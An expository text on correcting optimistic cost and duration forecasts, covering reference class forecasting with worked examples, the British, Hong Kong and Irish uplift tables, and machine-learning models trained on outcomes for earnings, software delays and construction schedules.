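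Records should include the funding route, the number of bidders, who is liable for overruns and the dates when the rules changed, so that a modeller can fit the correction to projects estimated before a rule change and test it on those estimated after. If the correction fails that test, the causes have probably shifted, and the model needs outcomes from projects estimated under the new rules, which may take years to arrive.

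## Correcting an estimate with the record of similar projects

A funder that has matched old estimates with their outcomes can use those records to correct the next estimate, with little more mathematics than sorting a list. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster takes a group of similar finished projects, called the reference class, looks at how far their costs departed from their estimates, and treats the new project as another member of the group. This method turns Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into a procedure and is the simplest kind of outcome-grounded forecast. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi prepared the first version for practical use for the British Department for Transport in 2004.

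### Ten old projects and one new estimate

Suppose a city plans a library that its architects estimate at 100 million. The city has records of ten similar buildings, with all costs in constant prices and all estimates dating from the decision to build. From lowest to highest, their overrun ratios are

0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30, 1.45, 1.60, 2.00, 3.00

The city must now choose how large a chance of overrun it will accept. If it accepts 50%, the forecaster uses the median, 1.25, and the estimate becomes 125 million. The added 25% is the uplift. If the city accepts only 20%, the forecaster uses 1.60, which only two of the ten buildings exceeded, and the estimate becomes 160 million.

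The forecaster then asks whether the library is riskier or safer than the ten buildings and can adjust the uplift accordingly. This adjustment can reintroduce optimism, because most sponsors think their project is safer than average. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, therefore advise making it only on hard evidence.

The corrected figures still depend on the architects' estimate. If the architects had written 50 million, the corrected figures would be 62.5 and 80 million. The method keeps what the estimators know about the relative size of projects and corrects only the overall level of their estimates. This makes sense if their errors resemble those of the Waterloo students, who predicted dates that were too early but in roughly the right order.

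With only ten projects, 160 million is less safe than it looks. If the library is like the ten buildings, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of eleven places in the sorted list, from below 0.95 to above 3.00. Three of those places are above 1.60, so the chance of overrun is 3/11, or 27%. With 20 projects, the same rule gives 5/21, or 24%, and with several hundred the difference hardly matters. Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider 20 to 30 projects enough to start with.

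### Long tails and the choice of percentile

The mean of the ten ratios is 1.465, well above the median. The building that cost three times its estimate accounts for more than half of the gap. Without it, the mean would be 1.29 and the median 1.20.

Overruns on real projects have the same lopsided shape. A project can't come in more than 100% under budget, but it can cost several times its estimate. Statisticians call this a long tail, and it means the best budget for one project can be a bad budget for many. If the city builds ten more buildings, each estimated at 100 million, and the old ratios repeat exactly, the total cost is 1,465 million.

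| Budget for each building | Buildings over budget | Total budget | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (median) | 5 | 1,250 | −215 |
| 146.5 (mean) | 3 | 1,465 | 0 |
| 160 (80% level) | 2 | 1,600 | 135 |

Flyvbjerg recommends the median for investors with many projects, because savings on some can offset overruns on others. In this example the savings don't cover the overruns and the city ends up 215 million short, so an investor with many projects needs the mean instead.

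The gap is much larger for dams. For a public inquiry into Muskrat Falls, a hydroelectric scheme in eastern Canada, Flyvbjerg and Budzier collected the cost overruns of 274 hydroelectric projects. They used them to draw a curve showing the uplift a funder needs for any chosen chance of overrun. The uplift is 34% for an even chance and 104% for a 20% chance. The average overrun was 96%, so a funder who built many dams of similar size and added 34% to each estimate would pay about 46% more than budgeted.

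That average also depends heavily on a few projects. The Visegrad dam, built between 1980 and 1995, cost about 52 times its estimate. It alone adds about 19 percentage points to the average, though removing it would hardly change the median. Yugoslavia had hyperinflation during that period, so converting the dam's cost to constant prices must have been difficult.

The right figure therefore depends on the decision. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest using the mean to decide whether a project is worth building, and the 80% or 90% level to check whether the funder could afford a bad result. Suppose the library is worth 150 million to the city. It is just worth building at the mean forecast of 146.5 million, but the city would reject it if it used 160 million instead, even though such libraries are on average worth slightly more than they cost.

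*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes a case where this kind of mistake may have mattered. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that applying reference class forecasting would have stopped some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the projects' overall economic performance.

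Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe a system that releases a budget in stages. In the library example, the manager of the main contract could spend up to the 30% level, 105 million. The project manager could approve spending up to 125 million, and the city would control the rest of the 160 million. The limits are meant to stop people from spending a reserve just because it exists.

### Why the forecaster can leave motives aside

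The correction multiplies a new estimate by an old ratio of outcome to estimate:

corrected estimate = new E × (Y/E from the reference class)

The correction doesn't use the honest estimate H. If the median ratio is 1.25, an estimate of 100 is corrected to 125, whether authors expected 125 and wrote 100 or sincerely expected 100 and were surprised.

The forecaster doesn't have to judge the estimators' motives, but does have to assume that new estimates are misstated about as much as the old ones were. Suppose the library's architects already know the record, think the building will cost 125 million and honestly write 125. The median uplift would raise this to 156 million, penalising them for other people's optimism. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues. The assumption can also fail if the rules change, or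 if sponsors lower their figures because they expect an uplift.

The assumption also fails when past overruns are measured from a baseline that doesn't match the estimate's. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say the most common error is to apply overruns measured from contract award to an estimate made at an earlier decision.

Motives matter when deciding who should carry out the correction. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports a disagreement about this. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that the method reduces deliberate bias as well as honest optimism, provided an independent agency does the check. Flyvbjerg had written that its potential is low where misstatement is deliberate, because a city competing for a rail grant doesn't want an accurate forecast. The two views are compatible, since the method can correct a dishonest estimate even though the person who made the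 estimate has no reason to use it.

The first recorded use of this method followed Kahneman's condition. In 2004, the engineering firm Arup reviewed plans for a second Edinburgh tram line for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the new British uplifts for rail to the base cost. Applying them to the £320 million would have counted the allowance for risk twice. With the uplifts, the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance.

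Arup warned that even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts came from estimates made when projects were approved for building, and the tram plan was at a much earlier stage. The British rules allowed a smaller uplift for projects with strong evidence of risk reduction, but Arup found the tram's case for one weak.

### Uplifts in Britain, Hong Kong and Ireland

The Department for Transport later commissioned new uplifts from the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, which published them in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The number of rail projects in the data rose from 46 to 355, roads from 172 to 977, and bridges and tunnels from 34 to 117. The table compares the uplifts at the full business case, the last approval stage before construction.

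| Project type | 50% level, 2004 | 50% level, 2020 | 80% level, 2004 | 80% level, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Rail | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The median uplift for rail fell by half. With the 2020 figure, the Edinburgh tram line would have had a median forecast of £303 million, and the promoter's £320 million would have looked like enough for an even chance of staying within budget. The 80% forecast would have been £408 million, almost the same as Arup's. So a larger sample can change whether the same estimate looks adequate.

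The new study also covers earlier approval stages. For rail, the 80th-percentile uplift falls from 121% at the strategic outline case to 77% at the outline case and 60% at the full business case. The median uplift is 19% at all three stages. Eliasson found a similar pattern in Sweden, where the typical project's cost changed little during planning but the costs of a minority rose enormously.

But the early-stage figures seem to contain less information than the number of tables suggests. For rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and rolling stock, the 80% uplift is exactly 17 points higher at the outline case and 61 points higher at the strategic outline case. These differences are unlikely to be identical by chance. Oxford Global Projects probably estimated one adjustment and applied it to all five project types, so the agreement between them isn't independent evidence.

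Like Flyvbjerg and Budzier, the consultancy suggests using the mean for economic appraisal, but it leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of projects. This makes the mean more stable, since no single disaster can move it much, but too low for a funder who has to pay for the disasters. In the library example, dropping the lowest and highest ratios reduces the mean from 1.465 to about 1.34, and a city that used the lower mean to budget for ten buildings would be about 128 million short.

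Benefits can be corrected in the same way, usually downward. Rail projects in the British study had on average 25% fewer passengers than forecast and cost 30% more than estimated. Suppose a proposed railway has estimated benefits of 150 and an estimated cost of 100, and its benefits are proportional to its passengers. A ministry that corrected only the cost would still approve it, because the benefits of 150 would exceed the corrected cost of 130. Correcting the benefits as well reduces them to 112.5, so the railway is no longer worth building.

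Hong Kong's Development Bureau started using the method in 2014. Flyvbjerg and Budzier write that Britain uses broad classes of project, such as "rail", while Hong Kong built a separate class for each government department. Planners there have to compare a project's estimate with the record at three points: when the project enters an agency's plan, after the feasibility study and at the final decision to build. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, researchers checked the distribution of forecasting errors for roads by comparing 25 local projects with 863 similar projects elsewhere.

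Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *Reference Class Forecasting* is the Irish roads agency's own guidance. The agency identified 124 road schemes finished since 1994, but only 40 had enough data on estimates made before the planning application, and 50 on those made just before contract award. The median uplifts for the two stages, applied to the base cost without any allowance for risk, are 10% and 7.5%, much lower than for dams. When the agency's usual risk allowances were included, the typical road cost 8% less than the first estimate, so there was little overall optimism left to correct.

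The agency makes two forecasts for each scheme, one from the reference class and one from a detailed analysis of the scheme's own risks, and experts choose between them. In one worked example, a road has a base cost of €22.43 million. The reference class gives €24.67 million and the risk analysis gives €24.31 million. The experts choose the reference class forecast because they have no evidence that the road is less risky than average. In the other example, the reference class gives €51.64 million and the risk analysis gives €59.50 million. The experts choose the risk analysis forecast because this road has two large bridges and very poor ground.

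Each choice is reasonable, but both lead to the higher figure. If staff routinely chose the higher figure, costs would exceed the forecasts less than half the time, and the agency could no longer call them median forecasts. The agency could check for this by recording both figures and comparing them with the final cost.

The Irish government has since returned to the subject in *Transport Perspective on Reference Class Forecasting* (2025), a staff paper from its economic service, IGEES. The Department of Transport, on its *Strategic Research and Analysis Division (SRAD)* page (2024), says the method is meant to show decision-makers the range of possible outcomes, including problems nobody has identified yet.

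### A few close cases or many loose ones

No two projects are the same, so someone has to decide which ones belong in the reference class. Suppose a city plans a metro line. Metro lines cost on average 1.40 times their estimates, and rail projects of all kinds cost 1.25 times theirs, but the city doesn't know either average. The ratio of cost to estimate for individual projects has a standard deviation of 0.4.

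If the city averages five metro lines, the typical error in its average is 0.4/√5, or about 0.18. If it averages 80 rail projects, random error is small, but the average is too low by 0.15 because most of those projects aren't metros. The combined error is √(0.15² + 0.4²/80), or about 0.16, so the rail average is slightly better. With ten metro lines, the error in the metro average falls to 0.13, which makes it the better choice.

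The city can't do this calculation exactly, because it would need to know how much metros differ from other railways. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects that found the same trade-off. Matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable.

Forecasters often use a statistical test to decide whether to split a class. Oxford Global Projects found no significant difference between the overruns of bridges and tunnels, so it kept them together. Projects planned to take longer had larger overruns, about 13% for three-year projects and 30% for ten-year ones. The relationship was no longer significant once the analysts accounted for project type, so they didn't split the classes by duration.

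A test on a handful of projects can easily miss a real difference, though. The British study includes only six bridges and tunnels from the UK. They overran by 60% on average, compared with 28% for the whole international class. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), so the consultancy recommended the international uplift. With so few cases this may well be the better choice, but the test doesn't show that British bridges and tunnels overrun by the same amount as the others. If the six are typical, the recommended uplift is far too low.

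The Canadian dams raise the same problem in the other direction. Their average overrun was 41%, compared with 99% elsewhere. Flyvbjerg and Budzier included them in the worldwide class because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but there were only 19 Canadian dams. About half of those had no overrun, so a Canadian class would give a median uplift close to zero instead of 34%. A Canadian dam's sponsor would have an obvious reason to prefer the Canadian class, and its critics would have one to prefer the worldwide class.

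A ministry can limit this kind of choice by fixing the classes before anyone submits an estimate, as Britain does. It can also compromise between the two classes. Cantarelli and colleagues describe methods that keep a broad class but give more weight to the most similar projects. For the metro, each of the ten metro lines might count three times as much as each of the other railways. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and the reviewers caution that one recent version has had little testing.

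Some projects have no close precedents. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so one team proposed a reference class of other projects that were similarly new and complicated. A funder can at least learn from such a class that first attempts tend to go badly over budget, but it would be unwise to put much trust in its exact percentiles.

### Whether corrected estimates are more accurate

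Park compared budgets with final costs for 107 large transport projects, 39 in the UK and 68 in the US. All were approved after 2003, when Britain adopted reference class forecasting, and finished before 2019. The British projects overran by an average of 5%. A review commissioned by the Treasury before the change found an average overrun of 38% for 50 large public projects. Park credits the method with the improvement.

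Part of this fall is automatic because Park's budgets include allowances for risk. A higher uplift therefore reduces the measured overrun even if the projects cost as much as before. The smaller overrun still counts as better forecasting, but it doesn't mean that costs fell.

The uplift also can't explain the whole fall. Of the 39 British projects, 35 were roads, for which the median uplift was 15%. Raising the budgets by 15% would lower an average ratio of 1.38 to 1.38/1.15 = 1.20, an overrun of 20% rather than 5%.

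A change in the mix of projects probably accounts for much of the rest. The earlier review covered many kinds of public project, and roads tend to overrun less than most. In the 2002 study by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, roads overran by an average of 20.4%. Starting from that figure, the calculation gives 1.204/1.15 = 1.047, or an overrun of 4.7%, which matches the average for Park's British roads. The close match may be luck, since the roads in the 2002 study came from many countries. But it suggests that the uplift worked roughly as designed, and that the real improvement was nearer 16 percentage points than 33.

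Other explanations are possible. Estimating methods and project management may have improved over the same years. Park left out projects that were cancelled or still under construction, and a road that took more than 15 years to build could not have been in the sample. The significance test also treated the earlier 38% as an exact figure, although it came from only 50 projects.

The comparison with the US helps account for improvements that happened everywhere. American planners used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random costs for the parts of a project and adds them up to get a range of totals. Their budgets were supposed to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of projects stayed within them. British budgets were supposed to have a 50% chance, and 62% of projects stayed within them.

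The American result is good evidence that the simulations were too optimistic, as one would expect if planners chose optimistic ranges for the parts. The British result is harder to interpret because the budgets may have been about right or a little too generous. If each project had a 50% chance of staying within budget, 24 or more of the 39 would still do so about 10% of the time.

The average overruns differ less, at 5.3% in Britain and 7.7% in the US. Park also recalculated the British budgets as if they too had aimed for 70%, and the British average became an underrun of 4.7%. The difference from the US was then significant for all projects together (p = 0.03) but not for roads alone (p = 0.09). The two countries also differ in their contracts, planning laws and sources of funding, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the forecasting method.

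Forecasts for single British projects were still uncertain, with final costs ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. An uplift moves the whole distribution closer to the budget but doesn't narrow it.

Most of the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favour the method, with conditions. In a database of 420 Turkish public buildings, it gave the best forecasts before the design was complete, but simple regression and another statistical method did better afterwards. Another study found that it beat Monte Carlo simulation only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the new one. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for it, because forecasts there were already fairly accurate.

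Many of these tests are retrospective. Researchers take finished projects, apply an uplift from similar ones and check whether the corrected estimate is closer to the final cost. This can show that the old estimates were too low by a predictable amount, but not what happens when planners know that someone will apply the uplift. Park's data on real budgets are therefore valuable despite their problems.

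In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, Themsen (2019) followed one project whose planners used the method from the start. In 2009, the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace the country's railway signals. The project seemed to go well until late 2015, when the organisation in charge admitted difficulties. Its chief executive resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years, the new managers announced that the project would use up its 4.3 billion kroner reserve, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned.

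Themsen concludes that the method didn't produce an accurate estimate, and argues that no technique can remove bias because people with their own interests make every estimate. The case shows that using a reference class doesn't guarantee success. But it can't show that the method fails in general, because even good forecasts with an 80% chance of being enough will be too low for one project in five. The delay and the reduced ambitions also show that adding an uplift to the cost estimate doesn't solve other problems.

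### Correcting an effect without explaining it

Critics object that the method corrects for overruns without addressing their causes. Pinto, who co-wrote the 2025 review, has made this argument, and Love and others call the uplift a contingency on top of a contingency. If roads overran because engineers skimped on ground surveys, an uplift adds money to the next road's budget but doesn't ensure that the ground is surveyed properly. It might even make the survey seem less urgent, since there is now a budget for surprises.

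The usual reply is that a forecaster doesn't need to know the cause. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that the final costs of past projects include the effects of risks that nobody had identified, so an uplift allows for such risks, which a list of known risks can't do. Similarly, an insurer can price fire insurance for a warehouse from the record of other warehouses without knowing how the next fire will start.

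This reply is convincing for forecasting as long as the causes stay about the same. Cantarelli and colleagues also report the objection that a record of past projects can't measure true uncertainty, meaning events with no precedent. That's correct, but it applies to every forecasting method, and the lists of risks planners would otherwise use are no more likely to include events nobody has thought of.

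The criticism is stronger when a funder wants to reduce the cost as well as predict it. An uplift of 104% for a dam is so large that many funders would refuse it. Flyvbjerg and Gardner suggest dealing with the most expensive risks in advance, which should shorten the tail of large overruns so that a smaller uplift is enough. But Cantarelli and colleagues note that there is no statistical basis for deciding how much smaller the uplift should be. If a dam's owner pays for extra drilling to study the rock, it isn't clear whether the uplift should fall to 90% or 50%. The record could help if it listed which earlier dams had such drilling, but the forecaster would then have to relate overruns to several features of a project at once, which isn't possible with a single sorted list of ratios.

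## Training statistical models on outcomes

A statistical model can relate overruns to many features of a project at once, such as a dam's height, the drilling done before construction and the number of firms that bid. Its builders can train it to predict the recorded estimate E, or to predict the outcome Y with or without E as an input.

### What to do with the estimate

Suppose two planned bridges look identical in a ministry's table, but each sponsor has drilled at its site. One site is rock, and the bridge there will cost 75 million. The other is mud, and that bridge will cost 125 million. Both sponsors submit estimates 20% below the cost they expect, which gives 60 million and 100 million. The ministry's finished projects followed the same pattern.

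| Design | Forecast, rock | Forecast, mud |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the estimate | 80 | 80 |
| Predict the outcome without the estimate | 100 | 100 |
| Predict the outcome with the estimate as an input | 75 | 125 |

The ministry never sees the drilling results, but the sponsors' estimates reflect them. A model with the estimate as an input learns from the finished projects that bridges cost 1.25 times their estimates, so it predicts the cost of both bridges correctly. Without the estimate, the model would get the average cost right but could not use what the sponsors learned by drilling.

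This design usually keeps the authors' private knowledge and removes their average slant. It works less well if sponsors understate by different amounts for reasons the data doesn't contain, because a low estimate can then mean either an easy site or a bold sponsor. If the two are independent, the best weight to put on a difference between estimates (in logarithms) is

weight = variance of private knowledge / (variance of private knowledge + variance of understatement)

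If the variances are equal, the weight is one half, so an estimate 10% above the average for its kind should raise the forecast by only about 5%. In the extreme case, a grant scheme caps costs at 50 million and every sponsor submits an estimate of 49 million. These estimates contain no information about the sites, so using them as an input doesn't improve the forecast.

Like a fixed uplift, the design fails when sponsors change how they write estimates. A model that doesn't use the estimate would avoid this problem, but it still wouldn't account for the difference between rock and mud.

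### Company earnings

Company earnings are a better test of this design than bridges, because companies report results regularly and databases hold over a million analyst forecasts to compare with them.

Analysts' earnings forecasts are usually too high. *Experts' earning forecasts* (Guedj and Bouchaud, 2005) studied American, European, British and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004. The average forecast was about 60% too high a year before the announcement and still 10% too high a month before. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) found the same pattern in about 460,000 observations for American companies from 2012 to 2019. Averaging more analysts' forecasts wouldn't remove this bias. In the 1987–2004 data, the forecasts were typically five to ten times closer to each other than to the result.

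Analysts have career reasons to be optimistic. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make a good career move, such as joining a more prestigious firm. When an analyst's own firm had underwritten the company's shares (helped to sell them), accuracy mattered less and optimism more. Analysts can also have incentives to be pessimistic. Nanyang Technological University (2025) reports that they tend to be pessimistic about the competitors of their firm's banking clients.

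van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, trained a model on realised earnings and used the analysts' forecasts as an input. They treat each forecast as a sum of three parts: public information, the analyst's private information and a bias, which can come from honest error or from incentives. The other inputs included the company's last earnings, its share price, 67 financial ratios and four measures of the economy. Each month, they trained the model on the most recent one or two years of data and forecast earnings that companies had not yet reported.

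The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree sorts companies into groups with a series of questions and predicts the average outcome of each group. In the paper's example, the first question is whether last period's earnings were above about 5 cents a share. Companies below that threshold went on to earn 6 cents on average, and those above it earned 73 cents. Further questions split these groups. If a group contains companies with forecasts of around $1.80 that later earned $1.40 on average, the tree predicts $1.40. This corrects the bias in the forecasts without anyone measuring it separately.

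The table gives average earnings per share and mean squared errors for 1986 to 2019.

| Horizon | Analysts' forecast | Model's forecast | Actual | Analysts' squared error | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.319 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| One year | 1.320 | 1.194 | 1.167 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| Two years | 1.771 | 1.384 | 1.387 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

The model removed nearly all of the average bias, but its squared error two years ahead was only about 6% lower than the analysts'. Most of the error for a single company is unpredictable. At that horizon, simply subtracting the average bias of 0.384 from every forecast could have done as well. It would have reduced the analysts' squared error by 0.384², or 0.147, to 1.862. Nobody knew the right amount to subtract in advance, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that at two years the model mainly corrected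 the overall level of the forecasts. One quarter ahead, the average bias explains less than a fifth of the improvement, so the model must also have improved the forecasts in other ways.

The analysts' forecast was the most important input, with about 20% of the total importance, and van Binsbergen and colleagues conclude that it contains information the public data lacks. As the bridge example would suggest, Guedj and Bouchaud found that ignoring analysts and assuming next year's earnings would equal last year's was less biased than the analysts' forecasts a year ahead, but about as inaccurate.

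Training on outcomes doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Expectations Matter*, a later comparison of many machine-learning forecasts, 80% failed to beat the analysts. The best one beat them consistently, mainly by correcting errors that were predictable from the analysts' past errors, the level of their forecast and the share price. Its advantage has narrowed in recent years but is still substantial for small companies. *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports that analysts' annual forecasts were typically 13.5% too optimistic, while its neural network's were typically off by only 1%. For quarterly forecasts, the analysts were more biased than the network but more precise.

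One safeguard is to start from the human forecast and change it only when there is evidence that this helps. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) summarises a model by Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma that can depart from a survey forecast only if doing so improved accuracy in a validation test just beforehand. From 2005 to 2023, its forecasts of corporate earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. This gain is much larger than those in the table, probably because the forecasts are for companies as a whole, so errors about individual companies largely cancel out.

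### Modelling the overrun ratio

For costs and durations, it is convenient to predict the logarithm of the overrun ratio:

log(Y/E) = f(project features, incentive features) + error

The function f can be a simple sum or something more flexible, such as a random forest. If it is a sum, each feature multiplies the correction. Suppose the model gives 0.10 for any transport project, another 0.12 for a tunnel and another 0.15 for competition for funds. These add up to 0.37, so it multiplies a competing tunnel's estimate by e^0.37, or about 1.45. Logarithms also treat a doubling and a halving of cost as errors of equal size. (They don't work for earnings, which can be negative.)

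The incentive features describe what the author stood to gain, such as the funding route and who pays for overruns. In the earlier example of projects that cost 100 on average, competing sponsors wrote 70 and those with assured funds wrote 95. A model trained to predict log(Y/E) can use the funding column to multiply estimates by 1.43 for competing sponsors and 1.05 for the others, which gives 100 for both.

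A column recording the relationship between an analyst's firm and a company would let a model lower forecasts for the firm's clients and raise forecasts for the clients' competitors.

A large coefficient on competition doesn't prove that sponsors lied, because the selection effect or a tendency for competing projects to be riskier would also produce one.

Converting the forecast back from logarithms can also make it too low. If the errors are symmetrical, exponentiating the predicted logarithm gives the median ratio, not the mean. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation s,

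mean ratio = median ratio × e^(s²/2)

With a median of 1.25 and s = 0.4, the mean is about 1.35. A funder who budgeted for many projects at 1.25 would run short by about 8% of the budget.

Some groups will have few projects. Partial pooling lets them borrow from the others by giving each group a weighted average of its own record and the overall record:

group forecast = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

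w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of projects in the group, σ is the standard deviation of projects within a group, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages. The model estimates σ and τ from the data.

The six British bridges and tunnels overran by 60% on average, compared with an international average of 28%, and the consultancy had to choose between the two figures. If σ is 62 percentage points, as for bridges and tunnels in the 2002 study, and τ is 20, the six projects get a weight of 6/(6 + 9.6), or 0.38, and the forecast overrun is about 40%. With 60 British projects, the weight would be 0.86 and the forecast about 56%. Membership in a reference class thus becomes a matter of degree, because every project counts towards the forecast but those in the same group count for more.

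The method assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes British bridges from the rest, except what the features already include. It also needs several groups to estimate τ. With only two or three countries in the data, the result depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions.

### Forecasting a chosen level of risk

A funder that will accept a 20% chance of overrun needs a forecast of the 80% level. Squared error can't provide this directly, since it leads a model to predict the mean. Quantile loss can. For a level q, such as 0.8, and a forecast F, the loss is

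q × (Y − F) if the outcome is above the forecast

(1 − q) × (F − Y) if the outcome is below it

At the 80% level, the penalty is 8 for a forecast that is 10 too low and 2 for one that is 10 too high. If a project has probability p of exceeding the current forecast, raising the forecast by one unit reduces the penalty by 0.8 with probability p and increases it by 0.2 with probability 1 − p. The two balance when 0.8p = 0.2(1 − p), so p is 0.2. Training therefore raises the forecast until only one project in five exceeds it.

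The ten buildings in the library example show the connection with reference class forecasting. A model with no features must give every building the same ratio. At the 80% level, the total loss is 2.67 for a ratio of 1.25 and 2.07 for any ratio from 1.60 to 2.00, and it rises beyond that. The lowest ratio with the minimum loss, 1.60, is the one the forecaster read off the sorted list. With features, the model can give a tunnel in soft ground a larger margin than a road across a field.

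A modeller can fit several levels to describe the whole range of outcomes. *You have a point* argues for such forecasts of company earnings, for which analysts usually give a single figure. High levels need a lot of data, because few projects have extreme overruns. Models fitted separately to each level can also contradict each other, for example by putting the 80% level below the median for an unusual project. To avoid this, modellers often fit the levels together or sort the results.

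### Projects that haven't finished

Durations, like costs, look better than they are if the records leave out unfinished projects.

Suppose a department has ten projects, each planned to take ten months. Five finished after 10, 11, 12, 14 and 18 months. The other five are still running after 13, 13, 15, 16 and 20 months. The median for the finished projects is 12 months, but the median for all ten must be higher because every unfinished project has already taken more than 12 months.

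Survival methods use the fact that an unfinished project will take longer than it has so far. The Kaplan–Meier method works through the finishing times in order. All ten projects lasted at least 10 months and one finished then, so the chance of lasting longer is 9/10. The next two steps multiply this by 8/9 and 7/8, which gives 0.70. Only five projects have records that reach month 14, and one of those finished in that month, so the chance becomes 0.70 × 4/5 = 0.56. Two have records that reach month 18, and one of those finished then, so the chance falls to 0.28. The estimated median is 18 months, because that is when the chance first drops below one half. This is 50% longer than the figure from finished projects alone.

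For finished projects, training a model with features raises the probability density it assigns to the actual duration. For unfinished projects, training raises the probability the model assigns to any duration longer than the time elapsed so far. A model that predicts 12 months for a project already in its 20th month therefore gets a large penalty.

This assumes that unfinished projects have the same prospects as similar ones that lasted as long. That is reasonable for projects that are unfinished only because they started recently, but wrong for cancelled ones, because managers tend to cancel projects that are in trouble. It is better to predict cancellation as a separate outcome than to treat cancelled projects as if they were still running.

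Costs are harder to model than durations. The money spent so far on an unfinished project is a lower bound on its final cost, but expensive projects tend to spend faster, so that bound depends on the cost the model is meant to predict. The simplest remedy is to train on projects that started long enough ago for nearly all of them to have ended, though this means using older data.

### Software projects at ING

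*Dynamic Prediction of Delays in Software Projects using Delay Patterns and Bayesian Modeling* (Kula, Greuter and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built for the Dutch bank ING and trained on actual outcomes. It predicts the delay of epics, which are large pieces of software work that usually take three to twelve months. The target is the delay as a share of the planned duration, so it depends on the actual delivery date and uses the plan only as a baseline and scale.

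The 13 inputs describe the work and the teams. They include how many other epics an epic depends on, the developers' workload and the share of earlier epics the teams delivered on time. The researchers also divided each epic into ten milestones and recorded how much work the teams postponed at each. The model gives the probability of no delay and a distribution for the size of any delay. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of possible values for each input's effect and narrows that range as data arrive.

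Kula and her colleagues trained the model on earlier epics and tested it on later ones. Its average error fell from 0.19 at the start of an epic to 0.04 at the end, or from about five weeks to one week for a six-month epic. Compared with a version that made a single forecast at the start, its error was 16% lower a tenth of the way through and 37% lower at the halfway point. The early forecasts were still rough, since an error of 0.19 is as large as many of the delays.

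The records also show why progress reports can be misleading. In the largest group, which made up 44% of the epics, the work was on schedule until the last few milestones and then fell behind. The typical epic in that group finished 17% late.

The main weakness is the choice of data. The researchers began with 7,463 epics and kept 4,040, removing any that lacked the status "Completed", had fewer than ten work periods or had extreme delays. The longest remaining delay was 83% of the planned duration. The data therefore excludes unfinished work and the worst overruns, so the model's upper forecasts are probably too low for a manager worried about extreme delays. ING's data is confidential, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis with those cases included.

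### Construction schedules

The company nPlan forecasts construction projects in a similar way. It says it has over 750,000 project schedules containing more than 2 billion activities. Its models compare the planned and actual durations of individual activities, predict how long each activity in a new schedule will take, and then simulate a range of finish dates.

The simulation combines the many small risks that planners tend to underestimate, but it must also allow for shared causes of delay. Suppose 100 activities follow one another and each has a standard deviation of 10 days. If their delays are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 100 days. If one cause, such as a shortage of workers, makes all the delays rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 1,000 days. A simulation that ignored shared causes would give far too narrow a range.

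nPlan calls its forecasting models highly accurate but gives no figures on its research page. Global Railway Review's *Machine learning technology to transform delivery of major rail projects in UK* (2020) reports on a trial by Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railways, on two projects worth more than £3 billion. According to Network Rail, the system could have saved up to £30 million on one of them by identifying risks early. That is an estimate of what managers might have saved if they had received the warnings and acted on them, and it doesn't measure the accuracy of the forecasts.

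nPlan says in Construction Management's *Transpennine Route Upgrade de-risks with nPlan's AI-led forecasting* that using historical data lets it "nullify" the effects of human biases. The railway upgrade's managers planned to replace their usual risk analysis with nPlan's system, partly because they could run it more often. Their decision suggests that they trust the system and find it convenient, but neither article reports how its forecasts compared with actual finish dates. An independent test would compare the errors of nPlan's forecasts with those of a simple uplift, using forecasts made before work began for every project, not just the successes. Historical data also can't correct every bias, because the forecast starts from the planners' schedule. If they left out an activity, the model has no planned duration to correct.

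Graph neural networks are another way to use a schedule's structure. Each activity is a point on a graph, with lines to the activities that must come before or after it. The network repeatedly updates its description of each activity using its neighbours' descriptions, so a forecast for the roof can take account of trouble with the foundations. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari, 2025) also includes crews and equipment as points, so its model can account for a delay spreading between two jobs that need the same crane. The model's average error was 23–31% lower than that of the best methods without a graph.

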